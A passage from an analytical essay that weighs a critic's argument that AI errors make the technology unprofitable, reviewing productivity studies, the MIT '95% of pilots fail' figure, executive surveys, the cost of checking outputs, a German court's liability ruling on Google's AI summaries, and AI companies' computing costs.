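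Workers report much larger gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The first trial gives reason to doubt such answers. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

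The 19% slowdown is therefore good evidence about one group of programmers using early-2025 tools, but weak evidence about anyone using later ones. Storm was still citing it in April 2026, two months after METR published the newer results.

### Did 95% of company pilots fail?

Storm's other main piece of evidence comes from MIT's NANDA project. Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations, and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences.

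The 95% refers to AI tools built for a specific task. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use successfully. The other 95% therefore includes many organisations that never ran a pilot. About one in four of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots, 50% of organisations ran pilots and 40% put them into use.

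Challapally and colleagues counted a task-specific tool as successful if users or executives had described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. They relied on interviews rather than company accounts, and described the figures as only "directionally accurate". A tool whose benefit was small or unmeasured would count as a failure. Estrada (2025) described the successful 5% in *Fortune* as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth, a narrower test, and Storm repeated a version of that description.

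The MIT team's main explanation for the failures is a "learning gap" rather than errors. The tools did not remember feedback, adapt to their users or fit into existing ways of working. But when the team asked people to rate the obstacles, concern about output quality came second, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. Some errors also result from the learning gap. A corporate lawyer complained that ChatGPT "repeats the same mistakes" because it doesn't learn from earlier edits. Better memory would prevent many of those mistakes, even if the model kept inventing facts as often as before.

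### What did businesses report in 2026?

Many businesses still reported little benefit from AI at the start of 2026. The accountancy firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives, and 12% said that AI had both raised their revenue and cut their costs, while 56% reported no benefit. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* cites both this survey and one of 5,000 office workers by the consultancy Section. In Section's survey, more than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, but two thirds of ordinary employees said it saved them two hours or less. Executives may be passing on AI-generated work for their staff to correct, which would explain some of the gap. Executives may also be overestimating their savings, as METR's programmers did.

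These surveys show disappointing returns, but they don't show that errors caused them. Storm sometimes makes that connection too quickly. He cites a survey by the software company WalkMe as showing that workers waste eight hours a week cleaning up bad AI output. In its headline, WalkMe attributes the loss to "technology friction", which could include any trouble with workplace software.

Meanwhile, the share of US firms using AI rose from 6% in January 2025 to 21% in February 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Storm cites. He treats both figures as signs of low use, which is fair, but the growth was rapid. In 2025 he had pointed to falling use among large companies as a sign that the tools were failing. The later figures cover firms of all sizes, so they don't refute that observation, but a general retreat from AI now looks unlikely. Growth in use is still only weak evidence of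 profit, because companies often adopt a tool before they know whether it pays.

### When is checking cheap?

In some kinds of work, a computer can do much of the checking. Programmers write tests that run code and compare its results with the correct ones. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic.

A model that is usually wrong can still be very useful if its answers are quick to check. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on only one attempt in ten, and each attempt is independent. It will need ten attempts on average. If a program can check each attempt in a second, the nine failures waste little except computing time. But if a person needs 15 minutes to check each one, the checking alone takes 150 minutes, which is longer than doing a 60-minute task by hand.

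Automatic checks also help with the errors that reviewers miss. In the earlier example, if a check caught nine out of ten of these errors and each one it caught took 60 minutes to repair, the expected time would fall from 61 minutes to about 26.

This is probably one reason programmers use AI so much. In Anthropic's data, which Storm cites, AI does almost 75% of programmers' tasks, the highest share of any occupation. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of all code within three to six months, and Storm replied that this was not happening. Amodei was wrong about the date, but in January 2026 Platformer quoted the founder of Node.js, a widely used programming tool, as saying that "the era of humans writing code is over". Neither that opinion nor the heavy use shows how much money AI saves.

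Software tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. Storm describes a study in which researchers from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba had 18 AI coding agents maintain 100 real codebases, each over 233 days. Three quarters of the models broke code that had previously worked. Proof checkers are stricter, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove.

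A quick check is also useless if people skip it. A lawyer with a legal database can confirm in minutes whether a case exists, yet Storm cites a count of at least 490 court filings in six months that contained hallucinations. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer because someone has to read the case. For a business strategy or a summary of a long interview, no program can confirm that the output is right, and a careful reviewer may have to repeat much of the work.

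### Who pays when nobody catches the error?

A company can make money from an unreliable product as long as other people pay for the mistakes. In its terms for the Copilot assistant, which Storm quotes, Microsoft warns users not to rely on Copilot for important advice. It also requires them to cover its losses from claims that arise from their use of Copilot.

Such terms don't bind people who never agreed to them. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over AI search summaries that had wrongly linked two publishers to scams. Vetrugno (2026) considers the false statement ordinary but the court's reasoning unusual in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, because the court held Google directly liable. According to PPC Land, German courts had for two decades held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement.

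The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the company's argument that users were responsible for checking them, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). This matters for the economics because a company that can't leave the checking to its users has to do more of it itself or accept the legal risk.

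The immediate cost to Google is small. Under the court's interim injunction, Google can be fined up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims, but not for every false summary. Most wrong answers don't defame anyone. Security Management reported that Google said it would appeal and that the decision was not yet final. If other courts adopt the same reasoning, the cost will depend more on how often the summaries make damaging claims about real people and companies than on how often they are wrong.

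### Are the losses due to errors or to computing costs?

AI companies would have large bills even if their models never made a mistake, because they have to buy chips and electricity, train new models, and run the existing ones for every customer. The business also has other serious problems unrelated to hallucination. Storm argues that data-centre chips have a useful life of only two or three years, while the big cloud companies spread the cost over six, and that cheap Chinese models are driving prices down.

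In one of Storm's examples, researchers built a chatbot for insurance agents that cut search time from 7.55 seconds to 5.13. *The Register*, a technology news site, calculated that this would save $121 a year in labour, while the chatbot cost $252 a year. On those figures, the buyer loses money even if every answer is right.

AI companies' finances also vary more than Storm suggests. Storm noted in September 2025 that OpenAI had never made a profit, and in 2026 he wrote that AI companies spend more on running their models than they earn in revenue. But Platformer reported in January 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $9 billion, and that the company had lowered its projected gross margin to 40%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, so Anthropic still expected to earn more from its customers than it spent on serving them. It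 could still make a loss overall, because the remainder normally has to cover training new models and paying most of its staff.

Storm's broadest calculation is also mainly about spending. He estimates that AI will add a total of $2.9 trillion to the US economy by 2035, while the industry plans to invest $4.5 trillion. The comparison leaves out gains in other countries, where the same companies also sell, and any gains after 2035. If the estimate is right, the investment looks excessive, but cheaper data centres would narrow the gap, as would more accurate models.

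Errors and computing costs affect each other. For example, the double-checking that Kalai and colleagues tested roughly doubles the cost of answering. Errors also limit what customers will pay, especially where checking the answers is slow. If hallucinations disappeared, the companies' computing bills would stay much the same and their revenue would probably rise. Neither Storm nor the business surveys show whether it would rise enough to cover the bills.
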